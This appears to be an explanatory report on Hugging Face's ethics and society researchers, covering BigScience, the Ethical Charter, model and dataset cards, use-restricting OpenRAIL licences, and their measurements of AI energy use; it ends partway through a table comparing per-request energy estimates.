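# Hugging Face's Ethics and Society Group: Documentation, Licensing, Energy Measurement and Open-Model Policy

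## What is Hugging Face's ethics group, and where did it come from?

Hugging Face is a New York company, founded in 2016, that runs the main public website for sharing artificial intelligence models and datasets. Anyone can upload a model to the site, called the Hub, or download what others have shared. The Hub also hosts Spaces, small demos that let a visitor try a model in a web browser. The chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), by Nvidia's chief executive, reports that the site has more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications.

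Since 2021, researchers at Hugging Face, including Margaret Mitchell, Yacine Jernite, Sasha Luccioni, Giada Pistilli and Irene Solaiman, have worked on how developers document, license and measure AI systems and how governments should regulate them. Outsiders tend to call this group "the ethics team". The name is slightly inaccurate because the group has worked in two overlapping structures, one of which is based on the principle that there should be no such team.

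Most of the models on the Hub come from other people, but Hugging Face matters to AI ethics because, as the host, it decides what uploaders have to fill in, what downloaders have to agree to, which content breaks the rules and what happens when somebody complains. An academic can recommend that developers describe their training data, while Hugging Face can give every uploader a form to fill in. American officials have noticed this position. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress wrote to the company in July 2026 about image tools that anyone with a browser could use through Spaces. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, the Justice Department wants to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI".

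The researchers publish papers under their own names, the company issues blog posts and policy submissions, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, makes his own statements. All of these reach legislators. Hugging Face lists Delangue's testimony to a House committee in June 2023, his statement to a Senate forum that September, and a separate Senate statement by Mitchell that November.

### A circle and a team

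The looser of the two structures is a circle of employees who call themselves the Ethics and Society regulars. Mitchell, signing for them in Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #1* (2022), described an open group from across the company who meet as equals. She called it "critical that we are not a dedicated team", arguing that a company can bring values into all of its decisions only if everyone involved learns what is ethically at stake in their own work. Engineers could presumably hand ethical problems off to a dedicated team. Outsiders can join the discussion through a public Discord channel.

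The weakness of this arrangement is that when everyone shares a duty, nobody in particular has the time or authority to carry it out. The newsletter's schedule is a small sign of this. Mitchell promised an issue every season, at each equinox and solstice. The third and fourth issues came out on schedule in March and June 2023, but the sixth came out in June 2024, when a seasonal newsletter would have reached its eighth.

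The Machine Learning and Society team is a conventional research team headed by Jernite. Hugging Face (2025), in a post for the team's third birthday, dated its start to June 2022, about three months before Mitchell wrote that the regulars should not be a dedicated team. Her statement is compatible with the team's existence because she was writing only about the regulars, and Hugging Face's *Machine Learning and Society* page says the team regularly contributes to wider ethics discussions at the company. Still, the timing suggests that a volunteer group would not have been enough for sustained research.

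Hugging Face's ethics team formed as BigScience, a large open research project the company had hosted, was winding down. The stated reason was that some employees saw an opportunity to continue the same kind of work at a company that could observe how people build and use AI on the Hub. Their first priority became to "start from the AI we see". By October 2025, the team counted more than 60 papers, tools and other outputs on the sustainability of AI, people's agency in relation to it, and its economics and regulation.

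Because of that priority, the team sees only what people put on the Hub, which does not include the most widely used commercial systems. Its members also study the platform of the company that pays their salaries, and publishing a finding does not oblige anyone in the company to act on it.

### From Google to BigScience

A paper that Mitchell co-wrote while at Google already contained much of the group's later agenda. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict words, could be too big. (A "stochastic parrot" strings likely words together without reference to their meaning.) They argued that the environmental harm falls hardest on the communities that gain least from the technology, and that text from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints. They recommended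 that developers consider environmental impact and financial cost first, curate and document their datasets instead of ingesting whatever is on the web, and look for research directions other than size. The paper lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether".

Mitchell and Timnit Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team together and left within three months of each other, beginning in December 2020. They say that Google forced them out over the paper. According to TIME, Google says that Gebru resigned and that it fired Mitchell for violating its code of conduct. Gebru maintains on her profile that Google fired her for writing about the dangers of large language models and raising awareness of workplace discrimination.

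Mitchell next joined Hugging Face, which had about 60 staff. Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*, an interview from soon after the move, dates it to August 2021. A profile on the directory site The Org gives November, but the interview is better evidence. Mitchell told Tech Brew that she had become good at "retrofitting" ethical processes into companies built without them, and that she wanted to work somewhere built with those values from the start. When the interviewer asked whether wider access to language models might speed up their harms, she pointed to BigScience, which had invited her to run its data governance. She also aimed to make documentation for models and datasets normal practice within a year, and to enable people to contest the use of their text as training data within five.

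BigScience began with conversations between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and the French bodies behind Jean Zay, a public supercomputer with nearly 2,700 graphics processors. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) explains that the project was motivated by private companies training the largest language models with no oversight from the research community or from the people most likely to be harmed. The project won a grant of computing time and grew from 10 proposed working groups to 30, covering engineering, evaluation, law, ethics and data governance. It produced ROOTS, a multilingual dataset of 1.6 terabytes, and BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), released in July 2022.

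Akiki and colleagues date the project from January 2021 to the closing workshop in May 2022, while some later papers date it from the public launch in May 2021 to BLOOM's release. The model paper, *BLOOM* (2022), reports over 1,200 registered participants, but Akiki and colleagues could trace direct contributions to the released work from only 365 people. They could locate 308 of these people, in 38 countries. Responses to the closing survey were positive about the collaboration, but they are weak evidence because only 24 people answered.

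The project is also in tension with the paper that came before it. Bender and colleagues had urged researchers to look beyond ever larger models, and BigScience built a very large one. Akiki and colleagues reply that the usual practice was to "train first, ask questions later", and that BigScience reversed the order by bringing lawyers, social scientists and speakers of many languages into the design. This is a serious answer to concerns about who builds large models and how, but a much weaker one to concerns about scale itself.

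BigScience also depended on Hugging Face, its host. It never became a legal entity and could not pay its contributors. When seeking consensus risked missing a deadline, Hugging Face often solved the problem with its own staff and resources. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have accomplished as much without that help.

BigCode followed in 2022, led jointly by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, and applied the open-collaboration approach to programs that write computer code. It is better described as a project related to the Machine Learning and Society team than as part of it. Both grew out of BigScience, and BigCode adopted the same family of licences, OpenRAIL, which permit free reuse but forbid a list of harmful uses.

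Gebru instead founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which *Timnit Gebru* (Satyanarayana, 2026) describes as an independent organisation for community-rooted research. A shared past at Google and a shared paper connect DAIR to the group, but their funding differs sharply. Gebru told Satyanarayana that research incentives need to be "decoupled from corporations or the military". A team inside Hugging Face cannot meet that condition, however free its members are to publish.

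### The Ethical Charter

Pistilli, a philosopher, coordinated the drafting of BigScience's Ethical Charter to give the project's volunteers a common basis for decisions. The charter distinguishes intrinsic values, which are worth having for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which are means to the intrinsic ones and which the project can replace if it finds better means. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis, 2022) lists the charter's five core values: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. Extrinsic values include interdisciplinary work, which serves inclusivity, and accessibility, which serves openness.

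*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction to transparency, which appears on most lists of AI principles. Suppose a developer truthfully states that a system collects all of its users' personal data. The developer has been transparent, but that is no reason to think better of the system. Transparency has moral worth only when connected to something else, such as accountability.

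Pistilli and colleagues draw on the American philosopher John Dewey to explain why they would write a charter for one project when governments and companies had already published so many general ones. For Dewey, values are "what we care about" and grow out of experience, custom and circumstance. On this view, people have to work out what is good in each situation, and general principles fixed in advance count for less. Pistilli and colleagues argue that charters meant to be universal end up too vague or do not work in practice. Even the Hippocratic Oath varies by country. The Italian version commits doctors never to perform acts intended to cause death, which closes the debate on assisted suicide, while the American version has no such line. Mitchell took the same position for the company in the first newsletter, where she declined to offer a global list of values. A later Hugging Face team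 working on models that combine text with other media wrote its own charter at the start of its project.

A charter also has no force by itself, so Pistilli and colleagues pair it with a licence, which turns values into terms of use, and a model card, which describes what a model can do and where it fails. In their scheme, ethics covers how people ought to use a technology, law covers how they must use it, and technical documentation covers how they can use it.

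The charter's drafters deliberately did not rank its values, even for cases where two of them conflict. They found utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics ill-suited to the project because, in their view, each works toward a single definition of values. They turned instead to the Confucian notion of harmony, in which differing values coexist and balance one another. In practice, participants kept talking until they had dealt with every major objection, and any member who disagreed with a value had a right to object. Jernite and colleagues report that in a few cases participants asked a core organiser to decide.

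That organiser cannot work out what to decide from harmony alone. Openness was a reason to give BLOOM to everyone, but responsibility was a reason to keep it from some people. BigScience distributed it openly under a licence that listed forbidden uses. That may well have been a sensible compromise, but nothing in the charter makes it the right one, and a group with the same five values could have chosen stricter limits or none. Dewey's followers would reply that a fixed ranking of the values would only have moved the vagueness elsewhere. That reply is reasonable for volunteers who share a goal and can argue until they agree, but the Hub is different because its millions of users share no project and its moderators have to apply one content policy to all of them.

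### People and ownership in late 2026

Pistilli is in charge of that policy. Her CV lists her as Principal Ethicist since May 2022, with responsibility for content moderation. Jernite's biography, in the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*, lists him as Head of Machine Learning and Society, after a doctorate at New York University and two years at Meta's AI laboratory. Neither document is dated. Mitchell's title is easier to date, because the programme of a 2026 conference on recommender systems, RecSys' *Keynotes*, lists her as Chief Ethics Scientist. Solaiman, who came from OpenAI, ran global policy from 2022 and became Chief Policy Officer in 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Irene Solaiman*. The company's policy team is separate from Jernite's researchers.

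Luccioni, formerly the company's AI and climate lead, has left. In May 2026 she and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal. BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture* quotes Gamazaychikov on the need for a "trusted, independent, third party" to advise companies that buy AI. They had already worked together on the AI Energy Score, a Hugging Face ranking of models by efficiency.

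A larger change, Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, is still pending. Nvidia agreed to the $12.9 billion deal on September 3, 2026. Huang promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. By late October the Justice Department was asking how the deal would affect competition, including whether Nvidia could use the Hub to hurt rivals. Delangue has since said that the upheaval in Nvidia's leadership in November did not stop the plan. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to close in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve.

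Huang's announcement covers chips, clouds and open models. He mentioned safety and model evaluation among the things Nvidia's engineers could improve, but did not mention the ethics and society researchers, and neither company appears to have said publicly what will happen to them. Up to $1 billion of the price is for an equity programme to retain employees, but the programme does not determine what they will be free to study or publish once Nvidia, the largest contributor of open models to the Hub, also owns it.

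## How do its model cards, data tools and licences work, and are they used?

A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, what data its developers trained it on, how well it performs and where it fails. Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They worried mainly that a good average score can hide failures affecting one group, so they asked developers to report results separately for each group a model might affect. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, broke down its errors by age and gender. When the program reported a smile, it was wrong far more often for older men than for any other group.

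Hugging Face turned the model card proposal into a form for developers to fill in. The text on a model's page on the Hub is its card, and labels at the top give the licence, languages and training datasets. The site's search filters use these labels. The company's *Model Card Guidebook* (2022), by Ezi Ozoani, Marissa Gerchick and Mitchell, added a template with notes on each field and a tool for making cards without writing code. It also divided the work among three roles: a developer describes the training, someone who understands the technology's social effects describes bias and risks, and an organiser looks after the whole card and answers questions about it.

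BLOOM, the language model from the BigScience project, has a fairly complete model card. It begins with the developer, licence and release date. The section on uses separates direct uses, such as generating text, from downstream uses, such as building a summarising tool with the model. It lists decisions with material consequences for a person's livelihood or wellbeing as out of scope, and harassment and disinformation as misuse. The training section gives the proportion of each language in the data. Under limitations, BigScience warned that BLOOM may overrepresent some viewpoints, reproduce personal information and present errors as fact. The environmental section says that the supercomputer ran mostly on nuclear power, but lists the emissions and electricity figures as "forthcoming".

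### What uploaders fill in

The form is optional, and in 2022 most models had no card. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 74,970 models on the Hub on October 1, 2022, and found cards for 32,111 of them, or 43%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Most cards had a section on training, but few had one on what might go wrong. Ozoani and another co-author worked at Hugging Face, so the study was not an outside audit, though its results were unfavourable to the company.

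| Section of the card | All cards with this section | 100 most-downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues detected sections by keyword, so they may have missed some information under unusual headings. Of more than 32,000 cards, they found only 639 with an environmental section. Hugging Face's own model-building tools had written 542 of those sections automatically, and people may have written the other 97.

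Dataset cards have a similar problem. The Hub's template has five parts: a description of the dataset, its structure, how its makers created it, considerations for using it (social impact, biases and other limitations), and additional information such as the licence. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that 7,433 of 24,065 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any content. These datasets received 95.0% of downloads. Among the 100 most popular documented datasets, 86% had filled in all five parts, but the part on considerations for use made up only 2.1% of the text.

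Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models, which makes the download figures less reassuring than they look. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of downloads. theCUBE Research reported even greater concentration, with 1.5% of repositories receiving 99.2% of downloads as the number of models grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. Hugging Face puts about half of models below 200 downloads, while theCUBE Research puts 85.6% there. Cards could therefore cover most downloads even if nearly every uploader ignored them. The quality of a few hundred cards also matters more to the typical user than the overall completion rate, and in 2022 most of the top 100 cards still had no limitations section.

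More models now have cards. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, with a median length of 238 words. Many of these models are adapted from other people's, and an adapted model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of the adapted models' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards and found that more than 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while roughly 60% covered out-of-scope uses.

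Liang and colleagues tested whether adding a model card increases downloads, using 42 fairly popular models with little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote a card of about 600 words for each model, which took 40 minutes on average. The researchers then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the second batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. In the first batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2% in both groups. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this explanation is weak because the holiday also fell within three weeks of the second. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that writing a card increases downloads.

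### Who has a say over training data

Jernite's work for BigScience was about who should control data, a question that arises before there is a dataset for a card to describe. In *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, Jernite, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) proposed that archives, publishers and other custodians keep control of their own collections instead of handing them over to the model's developer. Rights holders, including the people whose words or personal details appear in the text, could object. A new international body, the Data Stewardship Organization, would coordinate rules and agreements among these parties.

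BigScience carried out only part of this plan because founding an international organisation takes longer than training a model. According to the *BLOOM* paper, the project asked some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, for explicit permission, and kept the sources of its training corpus, ROOTS, separate so it could handle each under its own terms. It then released 223 of the corpus's 498 components for download and withheld the rest because of licences, privacy risks or agreements with custodians.

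The ROOTS Search Tool (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) partly makes up for the missing components by letting anyone search the entire corpus for an exact phrase or for loosely matching passages. It returns short snippets and masks personal information that its filters detect. A writer can therefore check whether BLOOM's developers used a particular text, which is impossible for most commercial models, but finding the text does not remove it from BLOOM.

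BigCode, the later project on models that write code, let developers remove their work from The Stack, its dataset of source code gathered from GitHub. Developers can enter a GitHub username in a tool called "Am I in The Stack" to see which of their projects are included. To withdraw them, they file a public request on GitHub, which BigCode checks before removing the code from the next version. Under the dataset's terms, anyone who has downloaded it should switch to the newest version, so that removals reach existing copies. Before training the model StarCoder2, BigCode set a deadline of November 20, 2023 for requests, and then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations, as Lozhkov, Li and colleagues report in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024).

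Ninety-one opt-outs are very few for a site with millions of developers. The low number could equally mean that few people minded or that few knew, which is why critics say that opting out is not consent. The burden falls on people who never asked to take part. Withdrawing code also doesn't change earlier models that were trained on it, and copies under other usernames may remain. BigCode's best reply was that the first version of The Stack contained only code under permissive licences, whose developers had already agreed to broad reuse. This applies to less of the second version, which also includes code with no licence.

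The group also built tools to inspect data before training. In *Measuring Data* (2022), Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues argued that researchers should measure datasets as systematically as they evaluate models, so that they can compare one dataset with another. Their Data Measurements Tool, a demo on the Hub, shows details of a dataset including duplicates, text lengths and the words that most often occur near identity terms.

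Such tools depend on access to the data, which most developers refuse to give. In *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023), Jernite argued for a minimum standard of public documentation. Without it, creators cannot find out whether a developer used their work, and outside researchers have trouble checking for bias or for test questions that leaked into the training data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that the Act also requires technical documentation. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the documentation but not from the summary.

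The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary includes much of what Jernite wanted. Developers have to report public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data separately, and explain how they handled copyright opt-outs. For scraped websites, though, they only have to name the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and smaller companies can name fewer. An illustrator with a small personal website probably won't find it on the list, but would have found it with a search tool like the one for ROOTS.

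Hugging Face and its researchers emphasise different things about copyright. The company told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on large numbers of copyrighted works is generally fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It reasoned that a model can produce many outputs unrelated to the expression in any one work, but acknowledged that some cases would be harder. The same year, Pistilli and colleagues pointed out that scraping artists' work could be legal and still be wrong to artists who value consent. The two positions are compatible, but only the first helps Hugging Face as a host of other people's models.

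### Licences that restrict use

Ordinary open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, let people use software for any purpose. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued for licences that let developers set their own legally enforceable limits on harmful use, as a complement to legislation. OpenRAIL licences combine such limits with free access. BigScience's version, for example, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others".

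Anyone who shares an adapted model must include at least the original model's use restrictions in their own terms. For example, a company that adapts BLOOM into a customer-service assistant can sell it, but its terms must include those restrictions, and so must the terms of anyone who adapts the assistant further. Pistilli and colleagues compare this to copyleft, the rule in some software licences that whoever builds on the code must share the result under the same terms. OpenRAIL applies this mechanism only to the list of forbidden uses and doesn't require anyone to share their improvements.

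The share of licensed models on the Hub with behavioural-use licences rose quickly and then fell. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, which Jernite co-wrote, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) found these licences on 1% of licensed models in September 2022 and on 24.0%, or 41,700 models, in January 2024. Image generators drove much of the growth, because Stable Diffusion came with such a licence. By downloads, behavioural-use licences ranked only fourth among licence families. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report the newest count, 12.1% of nearly 650,000 licensed models in May 2025, compared with 61.5% for open-source licences.

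The paper describes adoption as growing, but only the number of models (roughly 78,000) has grown, not the share. OpenRAIL's share may have fallen more than the counts show, because the 2025 count seems to include Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma licences, which have their own lists of forbidden uses, while the 2024 count kept Llama 2 separate. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts 19.0% of licensed models in April 2025 under licences written specifically for machine learning. The two 2025 figures probably differ because each team sorted the licences differently, but both are below the 2024 peak.

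The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objects to these licences on principle. Its definition forbids discrimination against any field of use, so a licence that bans even an obviously bad use does not qualify. The Initiative reasons that software remains a common resource only if nobody has to ask whether their purpose is acceptable, and that each developer would ban different uses. A medical researcher combining five models could face five sets of restrictions. The Initiative also thinks openness takes more than a permissive licence. Its *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that without the data and code, the original developer's decisions become defaults for everyone downstream.

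Defenders of restrictive licences answer that developers worried about misuse might otherwise release nothing. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who had chosen such licences, and a common theme was the tension between wanting to share their work and fearing how people would use it. The defenders' claim is plausible, but four interviews with developers who had already chosen these licences can't show how many others would have withheld their models without them. To reduce the confusion, the researchers proposed standard clauses for developers to select from a menu. They put a licence generator online in March 2024, and people had used it to make 308 licences by May 2025.

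Enforcement is a more serious problem. A licence usually relies on copyright, and Lemley and Henderson argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that it is unclear whether anyone holds copyright in a model's parameters. Courts in the United States and Germany have enforced open-source software licences, but McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested responsible-use clauses in court. They add that developers have few ways to discover a violation. A code scanner can detect a model inside a program, but not whether somebody is using the program to harass people.

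There is also evidence that use restrictions are lost when people reuse models. Most restrictions survive on the Hub itself. Laufer and colleagues looked at about 320,000 pairs of parent and adapted models and found that 15% changed licence, and these changes tended to be from restrictive terms, including OpenRAIL, to permissive ones. More restrictions are lost when programmers build models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 0.4% of applications built on models with use-restricting licences kept such a licence. This figure somewhat overstates the violations, because an application's own code can have a different licence as long as the developer also includes the model's terms. They still concluded that 35.5% of all steps from model to application dropped restrictions that should have carried over.

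Programmers neglect ordinary licence terms as well as ethical clauses. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of the models they checked with MIT, Apache or BSD labels lacked the licence text those licences require. A missing notice mainly creates legal risk for whoever reuses the model, but a missing ban on harassment removes a protection meant for people who never saw the licence.

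Pistilli and colleagues reply that licences can influence behaviour without the courts, because they also express a community's norms. They argue that most programmers have never faced a lawsuit over an open-source licence, yet broadly understand and respect each licence's terms. They hoped OpenRAIL would become a similar norm. So far, the audits and the choices of several leading developers are evidence against this. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with use restrictions in December 2024 and its R1 model under the MIT licence a month later. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and Hugging Face itself uses Apache 2.0 for its SmolLM language models.

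The move away from custom licences is far from complete. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, from July 2026, finds that leading releases still rely on them. Stable Diffusion's developers tried an open-source licence and then went back to a restrictive one. However, MoClaw's *Hugging Face Hub State 2026*, a company blog post, counts permissive licences on 71.5% of the 1,000 most-downloaded models, including Apache 2.0 on 49%.

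### Charter, licence and card together

Pistilli and colleagues pair the licence with a charter and a model card because the group never expected a licence to be enough on its own. A charter can name reproducibility as a goal, for example, but researchers also need the licence's permission to copy the model and the hardware and settings listed in the model card. The licence also depends on the model card, since its drafters need to know how a model fails to decide which uses to forbid.

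BigCode's licence requires anyone who shares an adapted version of its model to publish a model card of the same or better quality and document the changes. If people widely followed such clauses, cards would stay the same length as models were adapted and shared again, instead of shrinking by half.

BigCode also published a document broader than a model card. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), by Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, records how the project made decisions, who funded it, how it selected code, how opting out worked and why it chose its licence. It also covers the labour behind a filter for personal information, which BigCode trained by paying crowd workers in 35 countries to label names, passwords and email addresses in code. A model card has no obvious place for information about labour, and a licence or charter is even less suited to it.

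An outside comparison suggests that the documentation was unusually good for its time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about a model's data, labour, computing, capabilities and use. In October 2023 BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM that follows instructions, scored 53, one point behind the leader, Llama 2, and well above the average of 37. In May 2024 BigCode's StarCoder came first with 85, against an average of 58. Scores rose partly because developers could submit information for the second edition that they had not previously made public.

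## What has it found about AI's energy use and social bias?

Developers have no agreed standard for measuring how an AI system affects people. *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) lists what developers could measure, and was written after workshops with experts from industry, universities, governments and civil society. Seven items apply to any generative system, even before anyone has chosen a use for it: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A second list covers effects that depend on how people use the system, such as inequality.

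Third parties do most of the detailed measuring. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that Jernite and Solaiman advised, scored 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties. Scores ranged from 0, for nothing reported, to 3, for enough detail to understand the test. Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of this gap comes from the method, because the researchers found third-party sources by searching for evaluations but counted developers' reports even if they contained none. Hugging Face averaged 0.43 for its own models, below Google (1.30) and Meta (1.18).

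Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they need that help to find out how much electricity its training used. This is one reason the group's energy research began with a model whose records it could see.

### What training BLOOM emitted

A basic estimate of a model's emissions multiplies the electricity used by the carbon intensity of the grid, which is the amount emitted per kilowatt-hour (kWh). In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) applied this method to BLOOM's training, which took 1,082,990 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time. Each GPU has a power rating of 400 watts, so training used about 433,196 kWh. Emissions are measured in CO2 equivalent, which converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. The French grid emitted about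 57 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh, which gives an estimate of 24.7 tonnes for the training.

That figure covers only the GPUs' work. Luccioni and her co-authors added 14.6 tonnes for cooling, networks and servers that draw power even when idle, and 11.2 tonnes for manufacturing the hardware, for a total of 50.5 tonnes.

The emissions figures rely on approximate inputs. The researchers had no meter readings for the whole run, so they assumed that every GPU drew its full rated power. When they measured the computer cluster separately, it drew 200 kilowatts during training, or roughly 568,000 kWh over 118 days. The paper's two electricity figures add up to 690,000 kWh, probably because they count idle power twice, since a GPU's rated power already includes it. Using the measured power would reduce the estimate of electricity emissions from 39 tonnes to about 32. The manufacturing figure is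 also rough, because Nvidia did not disclose the footprint of its GPUs.

The computer's location mattered more than any of this. BLOOM used a third more electricity than OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size, but emitted about a third as much carbon because it was trained in France, where the grid is much cleaner. GPT-3 used three times as much electricity as BLOOM and emitted 20 times as much carbon. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimated BLOOM's emissions at 220 tonnes because it used the wrong location and electricity mix. Outsiders who don't know where a company trained a model can easily make the same mistake.

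BLOOM's final training run also accounted for only part of BigScience's emissions. By the narrow measure that gives 25 tonnes for that run, all of the project's experiments together emitted 66 tonnes.

Luccioni helped build two tools that do such calculations. CodeCarbon runs alongside a program and tracks the computer's energy use. The ML CO2 calculator gives a rougher estimate afterwards, based on the hardware, running time and location. In *Counting Carbon*, a 2023 survey of 95 models, she and Alex Hernandez-Garcia proposed a central repository where developers would report emissions.

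### Energy for each answer

In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) measured the energy used in inference, the running of a trained model, because developers train a model once but people may use it billions of times. They tested 88 models across ten tasks, using sets of 1,000 inputs and repeating each run ten times on the same type of GPU.

| Task | Average energy for 1,000 outputs |
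|---|---|
| Classifying text | 0.002 kWh |
| Generating text | 0.047 kWh |
| Generating images | 2.907 kWh |

The text figure is low partly because the models generated only ten new tokens (words or pieces of words) for each input, far fewer than in a typical chatbot answer. The least efficient image generator used about half a smartphone charge per image, more than eight times the median.

The researchers were most concerned about the emissions from using a general model for a narrow job. A small model built to classify sentiment emitted 0.32 grams of CO2 equivalent per 1,000 queries, compared with 4.67 grams for the general-purpose BLOOMz-7B on text classification. They saw no convincing evidence that well-defined tasks such as web search need general models. Their argument is strong for sorting reviews but weaker for search, because many people now want a written answer that a classifier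 can't produce. The general models were also more accurate on average at classifying text.

Inference can use more energy in total than training, but only when a model is used at scale. BLOOMz-7B would have to answer about 593 million queries to match the energy used for its training and later fine-tuning. Most models on the Hub will never answer that many, though a popular chatbot could do so within weeks.

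Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (February 2025) introduced the AI Energy Score, a label for models similar to the energy label on a refrigerator, and gave results for 166 models. The score covers ten tasks. For each one, a model answers 1,000 queries, one at a time, on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and repeats the test ten times. The score is the average energy used by the GPU, excluding the rest of the computer and the cooling. Models then receive one to five stars relative to others doing the same task, and text generators are compared only within their size class.

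The AI Energy Score's star ratings are much cruder than its energy measurements. The project divides the range between the lowest and highest energy use into five equal bands, so one very inefficient model can push nearly all the others into the top band. On the leaderboard, ten of the 13 text classifiers have five stars, even though the least efficient of those ten uses almost 19 times as much energy as the most efficient. The watt-hour figures are therefore a better guide for buyers than the stars.

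The second round of tests, in December 2025, covered reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Metz and Bass (2025), in *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff*, reported that across 40 open models, reasoning used 30 times as much energy on average. Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025), a version published the day before, gave the figure as 100 times. The increase varied widely between models. On the leaderboard, turning reasoning on raised the energy for 1,000 queries from 12 to 547 watt-hours (Wh) for the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and from 18 to 12,791 Wh for Hugging Face's own SmolLM3.

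Most of the increase comes from reasoning models generating far more text. The test prompts ranged from sports trivia, where reasoning is wasteful, to harder mathematics, where it may be necessary. Luccioni told Metz and Bass that "choosing the right model for the right task is important". The energy score alone isn't enough to make that choice, because it doesn't include accuracy.

### Company estimates

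Companies have published much lower figures for their own chatbots. Google estimated in August 2025 that the median Gemini text prompt uses 0.24 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a typical ChatGPT request uses 0.34 Wh. In Hugging Face's *The GPT-OSS models are here… and they’re energy-efficient!* (2025), Luccioni wrote that nobody could take Altman's figures "at face value" without much more transparency.

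| Estimate | Wh per request | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM as an online service | 4.0 | 16 GPUs, often waiting for requests |
| gpt-oss-20b, 100-token answer | 2.0 | Luccioni's test on an eight-GPU machine |
| Largest gpt-oss model, high reasoning | 8.5 | AI Energy Score, one request at a time |
| Typical ChatGPT request | 0.34 | Altman's figure |
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Google's own service |

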